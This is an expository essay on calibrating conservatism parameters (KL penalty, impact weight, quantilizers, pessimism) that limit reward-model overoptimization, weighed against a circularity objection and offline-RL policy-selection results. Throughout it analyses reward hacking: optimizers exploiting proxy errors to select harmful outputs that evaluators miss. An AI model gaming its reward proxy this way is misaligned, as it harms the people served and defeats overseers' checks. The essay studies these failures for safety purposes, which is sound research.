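# The circularity objection to calibrating conservatism parameters

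## The four conservatism parameters and what it means to calibrate them

People who build AI systems can rarely write down everything they want from them, so they give the system a proxy, a measurable goal that stands in for the true objective. The true objective is what people want, with harms taken into account. Pursuing a proxy too hard leads to bad results, and researchers have proposed several ways to hold a system back. Each has a conservatism parameter, a number that sets how far the system may go in pursuing the proxy. A more conservative setting keeps the system closer to doing nothing or to a base policy, which is some reference behaviour such as a model before reward training or a record of human choices.

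The circularity objection holds that anyone who can judge harm well enough to choose a conservatism parameter's value could have optimized against harm directly, so the parameter is either redundant or arbitrary. Whether the objection is right depends a good deal on what the parameters do.

### Why trying harder can make things worse

When a language model answers questions and a second model scores the answers, the simplest way to optimize against the score is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimization against the proxy.

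Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets a higher proxy score than any other, and that every other answer's true value equals its rank under the proxy, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw has an average true value of 0.50. Best-of-n selection raises this to 0.90 at n = 10 and to a peak of about 0.94 at n = 31. At n = 100 the average is back down to 0.90, because about one batch in ten contains a worthless answer, which is always selected. At n = 1,000 it is 0.37, worse than not selecting at all, even though the average proxy score rises throughout.

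Conservatism parameters are meant to handle a curve in which true value rises, peaks at the overoptimization threshold, then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this pattern to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

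The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they let a large reward model (a model that scores text by how much people would like it) play the part of the true objective, and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts to serve as proxies. They then optimized against the proxies and watched the "gold" score of the large model. For best-of-n the gold score followed

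$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' d),$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β′ are fitted constants. KL divergence measures how far a policy's output distribution has moved: for each output of the new policy, take the logarithm of how many times likelier it has become, and average. The curve peaks at d = α/2β′ and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues settled on this form with data up to n = 1,000, then ran a test up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the results well.

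Ordinary noise does not produce the fall. If the proxy equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, true value still rises with the proxy score, but more slowly than the score does. Gao and colleagues make this point and conclude that something else must cause the fall. In the toy example, the cause is that the errors are at the very top of the ranking, where the selection is made.

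The pattern persists with newer training methods. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model learned from rubric scores, and on medical questions outside its training distribution the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. It then declined while the proxy kept rising to 72%, and by step 600 the model was worse than at step 240.

A peak isn't guaranteed, though. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible shapes: steady improvement, rise then fall, fall then rise, and decline from the start. They also state a theorem that, for best-of-n and similar methods, true value has at most one turning point. The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. For example, suppose outputs at proxy rank x have average true value 0.36x − 0.64x² + x³/3, which rises, dips and rises again. Best-of-n then gives 0.0500 at n = 1, 0.0533 at n = 2, 0.0503 at n = 10 and 0.0533 again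 at n = 1,000, so it has two turning points. For best-of-n, the result does hold if average true value changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That seems a reasonable guess for many proxies, but it is an assumption about the proxy's errors.

### Penalties: the KL coefficient and the impact weight

The most widely used conservatism parameter is the KL coefficient, κ. Training maximizes the proxy reward r minus a charge for moving away from the base policy π₀:

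$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \kappa\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual reason for the charge: a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The problem has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, state as

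$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\kappa}.$$

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) proves in one line that π\* is optimal, by showing that the objective equals a constant minus κ times the policy's KL divergence from π\*. The reweighting of the base policy that gives π\* is called exponential tilting. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its relative odds rise by a factor of 2.7 when κ = 1 and about 22,000 when κ = 0.1. An output with zero probability under the base policy can never appear, but an unlikely one can become common if its score is high enough.

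How much the penalty helps in real training is less clear than the formula suggests. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty acted like early stopping, changing where on the curve training ended but not the curve's shape. They warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

The impact weight, λ, charges for changing the world instead of for changing the policy. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form as

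$$r(s) - \lambda\, d(s, b),$$

where r(s) is the reward the designer specified for state s, b is a baseline state, typically the one that would have come about had the system done nothing, and d measures the deviation between them. The inverse, R = 1/λ, is easier to read as an allowance: each unit of task reward pays for R units of impact. Lindner and colleagues add that λ corresponds to a constraint, since for a suitable λ the penalized problem has the same solution as one that puts a hard limit on impact.

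Everything then depends on d. Their example is a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases, whether that waste is harmless oxygen or toxic. No value of λ makes up for ignoring toxicity, because a high λ leaves the plant idle and a lower one may let it release a small amount of toxic waste.

### Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that limits selection directly. A quantilizer ranks the options of the base policy by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks at random among those in proportion to their base probabilities. In symbols, for an option a inside the top fraction,

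$$Q_q(a) = \pi_0(a)/q,$$

and zero for options below it. (An option on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over.)

No option becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was, and the guarantee follows from that in a single step. Let h(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that option a does. Then

$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,h(a),$$

so expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of Taylor's work, puts the cost of a 0.01-quantilizer at no more than 100 times that of the base distribution. If the base policy does harm once in 10,000 choices, q = 0.01 allows at most one in 100. The worst case occurs when every harmful option sits in the top 1% by proxy score. If harm has nothing to do with the score, the rate stays at one in 10,000. And once q is as small as the base harm rate the bound reaches 100% and promises nothing.

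The bound is attractive mainly because it needs no description of the harm, but it does require the harm to be one-sided. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits true performance into the stated reward and a hidden part, and shows that the guarantee weakens as the hidden part is allowed to be more positive, and disappears if the hidden part has no upper limit. This is because hidden benefits and hidden harms can cancel out in the base policy, which then looks harmless on average, while selection by the proxy keeps mostly the harms.

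Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In all three, the agent trained to maximize the flawed reward gamed it and did badly on the true measure, while the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better on a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including video pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. The quantilizers there were networks trained on a limited set of recordings, so they only approximated the rule in the theorem.

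Best-of-n sampling is close to a quantilizer. An output can be selected only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. So best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, a bound that *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses in its proofs. The quantilizer's harm guarantee therefore carries over with n in place of 1/q.

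Best-of-100 returns an output from outside the top 1% about 37% of the time, because all 100 draws miss the top 1% that often, whereas a 0.01-quantilizer never does. For the same cap, best-of-n therefore achieves a slightly lower proxy score on average. A commenter on the LessWrong post *explained simply quantilizers* calls best-of-n "almost as good" and simpler to build, which seems fair.

A cap of this kind is a likelihood-ratio bound, which means no output may become more than β times as likely as it is under the base policy. For the quantilizer β = 1/q, and for best-of-n β = n. The bound also limits KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, about 3.6 for n = 100. It is often less. With only two equally likely outputs, for example, it cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large n gets. A limit on KL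 divergence does not imply a likelihood-ratio bound, because it constrains only an average. A rare output can still become thousands of times more likely, which matters when the harms are rare.

### Pessimism

The fourth parameter acts on the score. Pessimism rates an option by a low estimate of its value, in the simplest version

$$\hat v(y) - k\,\sigma(y),$$

where v̂ is the estimated value, σ is the uncertainty of the estimate and k ≥ 0 sets how much uncertainty counts against an option. Say option A has an estimated value of 8 with uncertainty 0.5, and option B has 10 with uncertainty 3. At k = 0 the system picks B. Above k = 0.8 it picks A.

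Pessimism directly targets the winner's curse, because the options with the most inflated scores are often the ones the proxy has seen least of. But Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, warn that too much pessimism underrates good policies, which training then excludes. They regard KL divergence as a rough stand-in for uncertainty, and their experiments suggest it is quite rough. When they trained a reward model to be pessimistic and optimized a policy against it with no KL penalty, the policy moved far from the data and still performed well on a summarization benchmark.

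### Directions and symbols

The literature on these methods is a mess of clashing letters. A larger β means more caution in Beirami and colleagues, where it is the KL coefficient, and also in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), where it lowers the estimated reward. In Xu and colleagues a larger β ties the reward model more tightly to the data and so makes it less pessimistic. Khalaf and colleagues put 1/λ in front of the KL term, so their λ runs opposite to the impact weight. Carey calls q the "leniency", although a larger q keeps a quantilizer closer to the demonstrations. One letter and one direction for each:

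| Parameter | More conservative | Most cautious end | Least cautious end |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient κ | larger | base policy | maximizes the proxy |
| Impact weight λ (allowance R = 1/λ) | larger λ, smaller R | stays at the baseline | task reward only |
| Quantile q | larger | q = 1, base policy | q → 0, best option the base policy could produce |
| Pessimism weight k | larger | least uncertain option | estimated value only |
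| n in best-of-n | smaller | n = 1, base policy | as for q → 0 |
| Likelihood-ratio bound β | smaller | β = 1, base policy | no cap |

### What calibration is

Calibrating a conservatism parameter means choosing one value for it based on evidence or assumptions about harm. The evidence comes from a harm evaluator, which is any person, model or test that scores outputs or policies for harm after the fact.

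*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a small example from robotics. It studies models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, with a verifier that scores 75 candidates for each choice. The experiment replaced the rule of taking the top-scoring candidate with a random draw that favours high scores. It compared four degrees of randomness with the strict rule over 60 cases, with ten runs each. The harm evaluator was the number of episodes with a safety violation. No setting was best on both safety violations and safe task completion under every type of verifier error, so the results did not settle which one to use.

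Training against harm differs from calibration because it adds the evaluator's score to the objective, as a penalty next to the proxy reward, and the system searches for outputs that score low on it. Calibration changes one number and leaves the objective as it was. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm computes the setting at the peak of the curve from a sample of outputs that have both proxy and true scores. For the impact weight, Lindner and colleagues describe the cruder practice of starting with a high λ and lowering it until the system behaves as desired.

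In principle, someone can set a parameter from assumptions instead of measurements. For example, someone who believes the base policy does harm in one of every 10,000 choices, and who will accept harm in one of every 100, divides the first rate by the second and gets q = 0.01. But if the base policy's real rate is one in 1,000, the same setting allows harm in up to one choice in ten.

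## The circularity objection, step by step

Calibrating a conservatism parameter takes a harm evaluator, and so does training against harm. The circularity objection starts from that overlap:

1. Choosing a value for a conservatism parameter means comparing the possible settings by how much harm each one causes.
2. Comparing settings by harm requires a harm evaluator.
3. An evaluator good enough to compare settings is good enough to serve as the system's objective.
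4. So anyone who has such an evaluator can optimize against harm directly, and the parameter is redundant.
5. Anyone who lacks one has no grounds for preferring one value to another, so the value is arbitrary.

This numbered form is a reconstruction. No published work seems to state the whole argument, though parts of it appear in several papers. "Arbitrary" in step 5 means that the designer has no reason for the chosen value, though the value could still be a good one.

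Alex Turner, who helped develop one of the best-known impact penalties, suggested that an impact measure might stop a powerful system with an imperfect goal from ruining things "without assuming anything about the objective". The post *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* quotes this remark and doubts it. The doubt is fair if steps 1 and 2 hold, because whoever sets the impact weight then has to bring in some view of what counts as harm.

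### Why a setting seems to need a judgment of harm

The case for step 1 is that the right setting depends on something the proxy scores don't reveal. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* models a proxy as the true value plus an independent error. The system shouldn't optimize too hard if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are not especially rare, but it can go "full speed ahead" if they are light-tailed.

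Suppose that in one world true values have light tails and errors have heavy tails, and that in a second world the two distributions are swapped. The proxy is the sum of true value and error, so its scores have the same distribution in both worlds. But the highest scores are mostly error in the first world and mostly real value in the second, so the right settings are opposite. To find out which world they are in, designers have to look at the true value of some outputs or assume something about it.

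Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) describe the same choice in *Conformal Policy Control*. They write that any general method for safe exploration must contain a parameter that balances caution against ambition, and that people must either tune it from data or derive it from assumptions about the problem. Collecting the data may mean running an unsafe system. Assumptions make the method depend on the problem again, less visibly, through the practitioner's understanding of it, and people often understand least the settings where machine learning is most promising.

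They also point out that calibration is harder than it sounds because users know how much harm they are willing to accept, but the algorithms require a limit on divergence or a penalty weight. Without a principled way to convert one into the other, users learn the conversion by trial and error.

The objection is not meant as a case against calibration. Prinster and colleagues go on to build a method that calibrates on records of a policy already known to be safe. Offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of past behaviour, may also offer exceptions to step 1, since some of its theory sets the degree of pessimism from the amount of data.

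*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes another way to set a quantilizer's q, using a generalization bound. This is a mathematical limit on how much worse a learned model can do on new cases than on its training cases. The designer then needs evidence about how reliable the proxy is and doesn't have to compare settings one by one. But such a bound depends on examples that someone has labeled with the right answers, so value judgments enter at that earlier step.

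### Two meanings of "good enough"

The objection depends mostly on step 3, and step 3 depends on what "good enough" means. An evaluator can be good enough to compare settings, which means it ranks a dozen or so of them correctly by average harm, or good enough to search against, which means it is right about every output a strong optimizer could find.

Comparing settings can take very few judgments. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a way to reuse one batch of base-policy samples to estimate the true value of best-of-n for many values of n at once. Sort N samples from lowest proxy score to highest. In a random group of n of them, the sample in position k is the top scorer with probability

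$$\binom{k-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n},$$

so an average of the true values with these weights estimates how well best-of-n does. Say four answers, in order of proxy score, have true values 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2. The estimates are 0.45 for n = 1, 0.50 for n = 2, 0.375 for n = 3 and 0.20 for n = 4. Four judgments were enough to compare four settings and put the peak at n = 2, although a real calibration would want many more samples.

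Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens. The evaluator has to be right only about the answers a search might reach, but nobody knows in advance which those are.

An evaluator can pass the easier test and fail the harder one. In the earlier toy example, one answer in 1,000 is bad and outscores all the good ones. Here the bad answers count as harmful. The evaluator misses one harmful answer in five and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 20, and its mistakes are independent of the proxy. The table shows what happens under best-of-n. In the last column, the evaluator is part of the objective, meaning the system discards every flagged answer and picks the highest scorer among the rest.

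| n | Selected answers that do harm | Selected answers the evaluator flags | Harm when the evaluator has a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 12.1% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 52.4% | 18.1% |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 80.0% | 86.5% |

The flagged share is a poor estimate of the harm rate, but it rises whenever the harm rate rises, so with enough samples the evaluator ranks the settings correctly. Searching against the same evaluator works badly because one harmful answer in 5,000 gets past it, and a strong enough search finds one. The veto helps a lot at mild settings, but someone still has to choose n, so the evaluator doesn't replace the parameter.

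The argument therefore needs "good enough" to mean the same thing throughout, but it fails on either meaning. If the phrase means good enough to compare, step 2 is plausible but step 3 is false, as the table shows. If it means good enough to search against, step 3 is plausible, but step 2 requires far more than calibration needs.

A decent reply is that comparing settings is only easier than searching if the evaluator's mistakes are reasonably independent of the proxy's. To compare settings, the evaluator has to judge the outputs each one produces, and aggressive settings produce outputs that the proxy has already overrated. If the evaluator makes the same mistakes and misses every harmful answer in the example, the flagged share falls from 5.0% at n = 1 to 1.8% at n = 1,000, and the most dangerous settings look safest. People can't simply assume that the mistakes are independent when the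 proxy and the evaluator are both models trained on similar data.

Picking a setting is also a small search. Prinster and colleagues warn that choosing the most aggressive policy that still looks safe favours estimates that understate the risk. Suppose twelve settings each do harm in 2% of outputs, twice the designer's limit of 1%, and the designer tests 200 separate outputs from each with a perfect evaluator. Any one setting has about a 24% chance of showing two harms or fewer and seeming to meet the limit. The chance that at least one of the twelve does so is 96%. This bias is serious, but a designer can correct for it with more data or a stricter limit, whereas correcting for a search over 10⁹⁴ options is much harder.

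### Value inside the impact penalty

The literature on impact penalties comes closest to the objection, and it identifies value judgments in two places. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) begin by asking for low impact in general, to avoid listing every safety condition. They then concede that what people want is low negative impact, and that nobody can define the negative impacts ahead of time.

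Lindner and colleagues argue that the measure of deviation, d, has to reflect values before anyone chooses λ. They split the true reward into a part for the task and a part for how the system should treat the rest of the world. They regard a penalty on change as only a rough approximation of the second part, because changes can be bad, neutral or good. If the chemical plant's controller found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, it ought to use that method, but a plain impact penalty would discourage it.

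Attainable utility preservation, the penalty Turner helped develop, addresses some of this. It measures how much an action changes the system's ability to achieve a range of other goals, and designers can pick goals that reflect what they care about. Lindner and colleagues reply that picking goals that work well enough in every situation is again open to misspecification, the problem the penalty was meant to avoid.

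Turner and his co-authors loosely interpret λ as a measure of how misspecified the designer believes the reward to be. It is hard to hold that belief without some idea of the correct reward. λ also generally has to convert units of deviation into units of reward, so a good value for one penalty is little guide to a good value for another.

Adding toxicity to d does not make the penalty redundant. A designer who does this has written down part of the true objective, and one who could add everything that matters would not need a penalty, but knowing that toxic waste is worse than oxygen falls far short of that. Lindner and colleagues conclude that how to specify value inside the penalty is an open problem, and they still call impact penalties a promising idea.

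### The regress

The objection gets harder to answer if the objector gives up step 3. Even if an evaluator can compare settings without being fit to optimize, it still has parameters, such as the cut-off above which an output counts as harmful and the number of outputs it checks. If it is a trained model, the designer also had to choose how to train it. Making these choices well means comparing the options by how closely the resulting evaluators track harm, which takes another evaluator with more parameters. Wherever the designer stops, step 5 applies to the last choice.

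Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of starting with a high impact weight and lowering it. Designers who don't know the right weight also don't know how fast to lower it. They could spend a million steps in the range where nothing happens, and the next step could jump over the safe range into the dangerous one.

Suppose the system does nothing when λ is above 4.6, is useful and safe between 4.3 and 4.6, and is dangerous below 4.3. A designer who starts at 100 and goes down in steps of 1 tries 5, then 4, and skips the useful and safe range. Steps of 0.1 would find it after about 950 trials, but the designer would have no reason to choose 0.1 without already knowing roughly how wide the range was. Engineers usually handle this by overshooting and coming back, but here overshooting could cause the accident they are trying to prevent. Lindner and colleagues add that other common tuning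 procedures have the same weakness.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, also worry that people may not notice when they have left the safe range. A capable system may foresee long-term effects of its actions that its evaluators do not, and a finer step doesn't help if the evaluators can't see the harm.

However, the regress undercuts step 4. If every evaluator is imperfect and needs calibrating, then an evaluator used as the objective is another proxy and needs its own conservatism parameter. The objector can't claim both that a good evaluator makes the parameter redundant and that no evaluator is good enough. This leaves the charge that the parameter's value is arbitrary.

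That charge depends on whether errors shrink or grow from one level to the next. People calibrate thermometers against other thermometers without much worry because the errors shrink. In the table's example, an evaluator that missed 40% of harms instead of 20% would still put the settings in the same order, so a designer could be quite wrong about the evaluator and still choose the same n. In Armstrong and Levinstein's case, behaviour jumps straight from useless to dangerous, so a small mistake in the step size can be disastrous.

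The chain can also end in a preference. In Prinster and colleagues' method, the user states how much risk is acceptable, and the procedure converts that into a likelihood-ratio bound. The user still has to choose this tolerance, but it is a preference, so no evaluator could show it to be mistaken the way an estimate can be.

### Which step each reply denies

One reply to step 3 is that judging harm is easier than specifying it: people can recognize harm in outputs they are shown, or order a few settings by harm, without being able to write an objective that stays reliable under search. Naiff and Goel similarly expect impact to be easier to learn than value. They note that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful, regardless of whether they approved of it.

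The reply that a rough setting may be enough is aimed at what step 2 requires of the evaluator. If many settings do nearly as well as the best one, a crude evaluator can find one of them, and the regress is much less of a problem because errors further up the chain have little effect. This reply is weakest where the range of safe settings is narrow.

The third reply disputes step 5 on the grounds that errors in the two directions are not equally bad. Someone who has no evaluator, but has reason to think that too little caution is much worse than too much, has grounds for choosing a cautious value. Naiff and Goel also rely on this asymmetry, since a system that overestimates its impact loses some usefulness but stays safe. The difficulty is that in some cases there may be no setting that is both safe and useful, and the cautious choice is then a system that does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein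 regard the possibility of such cases as the central failure of tuning the weight.

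## Whether a setting can be chosen without evaluating harm

Steps 1 and 2 of the objection say that a designer can't choose a conservatism parameter without comparing settings by harm, and can't compare them without an evaluator. Offline reinforcement learning is a good test of this claim because its designers train policies on recorded behavior and have to choose a setting without trying any of the policies out. The recordings might show people driving cars or treating patients, where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive. The base policy is whatever produced the recordings. Each recorded step comes with a reward, so "harm" here means low total reward, and the methods below can't detect harm that the reward leaves out.

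Many researchers avoid the problem. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that most papers in the field report results for the best settings, which the researchers found by running the policies. Their example is Conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method that gives low values to actions the data don't support. Its developers tuned one of its settings by checking how the learned policies performed in the test environment.

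### Estimating a policy's value from recordings

Off-policy evaluation is the honest alternative. It estimates how well a new policy would do from data that a different policy produced. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) is a simple and popular version. It trains a network Q(s, a) to predict the total reward that follows if the system takes action a in situation s and obeys the new policy π from then on. A recorded step consists of a situation s, an action a, a reward r and the next situation s′. FQE starts with a prediction of zero everywhere and then repeatedly solves

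$$Q_h = \arg\min_{g} \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \big(r + \gamma\,Q_{h-1}(s',\pi(s')) - g(s,a)\big)^2,$$

where γ, a number up to 1, discounts later rewards. Each round extends the prediction one step further into the future. The average of the final Q over the starting situations is the estimate of the policy's value.

The weak point is Q(s′, π(s′)), the predicted value of the new policy's next action. Suppose the recordings show a robot driving to a junction, for a reward of 1, and then always turning left, for a reward of 2. The new policy turns right. No recording shows a right turn, so the network extrapolates its value from similar situations. If it predicts 6 and γ = 1, FQE estimates the new policy's value at 7. If the right turn actually earns no reward, the true value is 1.

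In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) tested how much this matters when the estimates have to rank policies. For each of ten simulated control tasks, they trained 256 policies with different settings and three learning methods. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions. Critic-regularized regression also copies them, but gives more weight to those with high estimated value. D4PG chooses the actions its value estimate rates highest, with no constraint to stay near the data. They then ran every policy for 100 episodes to find its actual value.

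The value estimates from training were too high on every task, most of all for D4PG and least for behaviour cloning. On the humanoid tasks they made D4PG look like the best method when it was the worst. Re-estimating the values with FQE reduced the error a lot. Among policies from either of the two imitating methods, the FQE ranking correlated above 0.9 with the true ranking on most tasks. But on the humanoid tasks FQE still overrated D4PG, and its ranking across all three methods was poor.

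Paine and colleagues read these results optimistically, and recommend using a method that stays close to the data and then ranking its policies with FQE. The advice is sensible, but it settles the main question of calibration before FQE is used. The three methods differ mainly in how tightly they hold a policy to the data, so choosing between them is much like choosing a conservatism setting. FQE could rank policies that stayed close to the data, but it was much worse at judging how far a policy could safely depart from it, and its errors favoured the least cautious option.

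Liu and colleagues got worse results with policies from a single pessimistic method. They trained 90 policies with Conservative Q-learning on Atari games, varying only the length of training and the conservatism parameter. FQE's estimates correlated poorly with the policies' true performance, and when they used FQE to pick one policy, it didn't consistently outperform a randomly chosen one. The results may differ from the earlier study's partly because Paine and colleagues measured the best of FQE's top five policies. That is an easier test than measuring only the top one, but it assumes that someone can run all five and compare them.

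### Tuning the evaluator

FQE has settings of its own, such as the size of the network and how long to train it. Paine and colleagues used the defaults, found that the length of training made little difference on the simpler tasks, and called the general question of how to choose these settings an open problem.

Designers who want to tune the learning method first have to tune the evaluator, which Zhang and Jiang (2021) call a "chicken-and-egg situation" in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. This is a concrete case of the regress. Miyaguchi (2022), in *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee*, sees no reason why tuning the evaluator should be easier than offline reinforcement learning itself.

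Zhang and Jiang try to avoid the circularity by checking value functions directly against the data. Most learning methods produce a value function along with the policy. If a value function is exactly right, its prediction for any step equals the average reward of that step plus the discounted value of the best next action. The Bellman error is the difference between the two. When outcomes are random, single recordings give a misleading measure of this error. If a step gives a reward of 0 or 1 on a coin flip, the perfect prediction is 0.5, but every recording differs from it by 0.5, so the perfect predictor seems to have an average squared error of 0.25. The usual correction fits another model, which also has settings to choose.

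Batch Value-Function Tournament (BVFT) corrects for chance by averaging. For each pair of candidate value functions, it groups the recorded steps so that both functions give roughly constant values within a group. It then averages the outcomes in each group and measures how far each candidate's predictions are from those averages. A candidate's loss is its largest error across all its pairings, and BVFT selects the candidate with the lowest loss. If the optimal value function is among the candidates and the data cover every situation and action, only the optimal function gets a loss of zero.

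The remaining setting is how similar two values must be to be grouped together. If the groups are too fine, each contains a single recording and the chance error returns, while groups that are too coarse mix steps that differ. Zhang and Jiang argue that the loss usually falls and then rises as the groups get coarser, so they try a range of resolutions and keep the one with the lowest loss. This rule worked nearly as well as choosing the best resolution in hindsight.

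On Atari games, BVFT with 50,000 recorded steps did about as well as FQE with a million. It did badly on simulated robots with continuous actions, where no method without settings consistently beat a random ranking, because the candidate value functions were poor. Zhang and Jiang then ran FQE with several settings and let a variant of BVFT choose among the results. This matched or beat the best single FQE setting. The slightly better of the two versions they tried had an extra weight, which they tuned on one of the robots.

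So an evaluator can sometimes choose its own settings, despite the circularity objection, but this requires assuming that at least one candidate is already good. Miyaguchi's methods, two of which have no settings at all, need a similar assumption. Their guaranteed error can't fall below a term that depends on the best FQE setting on the list. Another term shrinks only with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving it takes 16 times as many recordings. A multiplier on the whole bound grows as the new policy moves away from the recorded one. Zhang and Jiang suspect that their method will need some form of pessimism when the data leave large gaps, which would presumably introduce a conservatism parameter, but they don't know how to add it.

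### When choosing is as hard as evaluating

Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, choosing the best of several policies is no easier than measuring how good each one is. Choosing looks easier because a designer can know that one car is faster than another without knowing the top speed of either.

Policy evaluation and policy selection have matching definitions. An evaluation method is sound if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate is within ε of the policy's true value. A selection method is sound if, with the same probability, the value of the policy it picks is within ε of the best candidate's. Both definitions assume a finite decision problem with a fixed number of steps and bounded rewards, where the only information is a set of recorded episodes.

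A designer who can evaluate every candidate setting can also choose one. If each estimate is within ε/2 of the true value, the setting with the highest estimate is at most ε worse than the best, since it can be overrated by at most ε/2 and the best underrated by at most ε/2. All the estimates must be this accurate at once, so the designer has to make a failure less likely for each candidate, but this adds only a factor logarithmic in the number of candidates.

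In the other direction, a designer can use a sound selector to measure a policy's value. The designer adds a first step at which the system can either take a fixed payoff r and stop, or go on and follow the policy. If the selector picks the payoff, the policy's value is at most about r, and if it picks the policy, the value is at least about r. By changing r, the designer can halve the range of possible values with each comparison. For example, suppose a policy is worth 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the selector makes no mistakes. The selector picks the policy when r is 0.5, the payoff when r is 0.75, and the policy when r is 0.625. After seven comparisons, the designer knows that the value lies between 0.625 and 0.633.

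The designer invented the extra step, so records describing it can be generated without collecting new data, and each question reuses the same real data. The number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. An efficient, sound selector therefore yields a nearly as efficient evaluator, so if no efficient evaluator exists, no efficient, sound selector exists either.

No method can accurately evaluate every policy from a small number of recorded episodes. Liu and colleagues adapt an example in which only one action at each step continues the episode, and the recorded policy takes that action least often. Every other action ends the episode with no reward. The policy to be evaluated always takes the continuing action, so it reaches a reward at the end. With two actions and 20 steps, the recorded policy reaches the end on average at most once in 2²⁰ episodes, or about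 one in a million. The number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of steps.

This theorem supports steps 1 and 2, at least for designers who have only recordings and no further assumptions. It doesn't support step 3, because it concerns only a handful of fixed policies. Also, evaluation is hard here because of missing data, not the quality of anyone's judgment, so a designer who can draw new answers from a language model and have people judge them doesn't face this difficulty.

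The worst case also involves a very incautious policy that always does what the base policy does least. A likelihood-ratio bound rules such policies out. Suppose no complete episode is more than β times as likely under the new policy as under the base policy, and total reward lies between 0 and 1. The designer can estimate the new policy's expected reward by weighting each recorded episode's reward by how many times likelier the new policy makes that episode, then averaging. The variance of a single weighted reward is at most the average squared weight, which is at most β, so with N episodes the standard error is at most √(β/N). For β = 10, 4,000 episodes bring it down to 0.05. For the policy in the 20-step example, the same formula gives about 420 million episodes. The cap has to apply to whole episodes, because a cap of 1.1 on each step allows a ratio of up to 117 after 50 steps.

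Evaluation is easy near the base policy and gets harder as the setting gets bolder, which fits what Paine and colleagues saw. A designer can check cautious settings from recordings but may have no way to check bolder ones.

Liu and colleagues describe two situations in which selection is easier. In the first, all the candidates are equally good, so a random choice is sound even though their common value may be very hard to estimate. In the second, candidates can be selected by Bellman error. This requires data that cover what every candidate and an optimal policy would do, and at least one candidate value function with a Bellman error near zero. A value function can lead to optimal decisions without meeting the second requirement. For example, one equal to 100 times the correct function leads to optimal decisions but has a huge Bellman error, so the method would choose a noisy copy of the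 correct function over it, however much data it had.

When the conditions hold, the regress can end easily. Liu and colleagues train a network to predict the Bellman error. Because the targets are fixed, they can choose the network's size by testing it on held-out data, as in ordinary supervised learning. On small control problems, this often worked better than FQE when data were scarce. Using FQE to pick ten policies and then the Bellman error to pick one of them worked better than either method alone.

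But designers usually can't verify the conditions from recordings. On the Atari games, the Bellman-error method also failed to beat random choice consistently. In one case it tended to pick barely trained value functions, probably because their predictions were small, which kept their errors small. FQE often failed by greatly overrating one candidate, so Liu and colleagues had it reject any policy whose estimate exceeded the maximum possible reward by more than 100. They set this cut-off, a crude form of pessimism, by hand.

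### Methods that replace or adapt the KL coefficient

The same question arises for language and image models. Developers usually tune the KL coefficient κ by training with several values and comparing the results, and some recent methods are meant to make this tuning unnecessary or less important.

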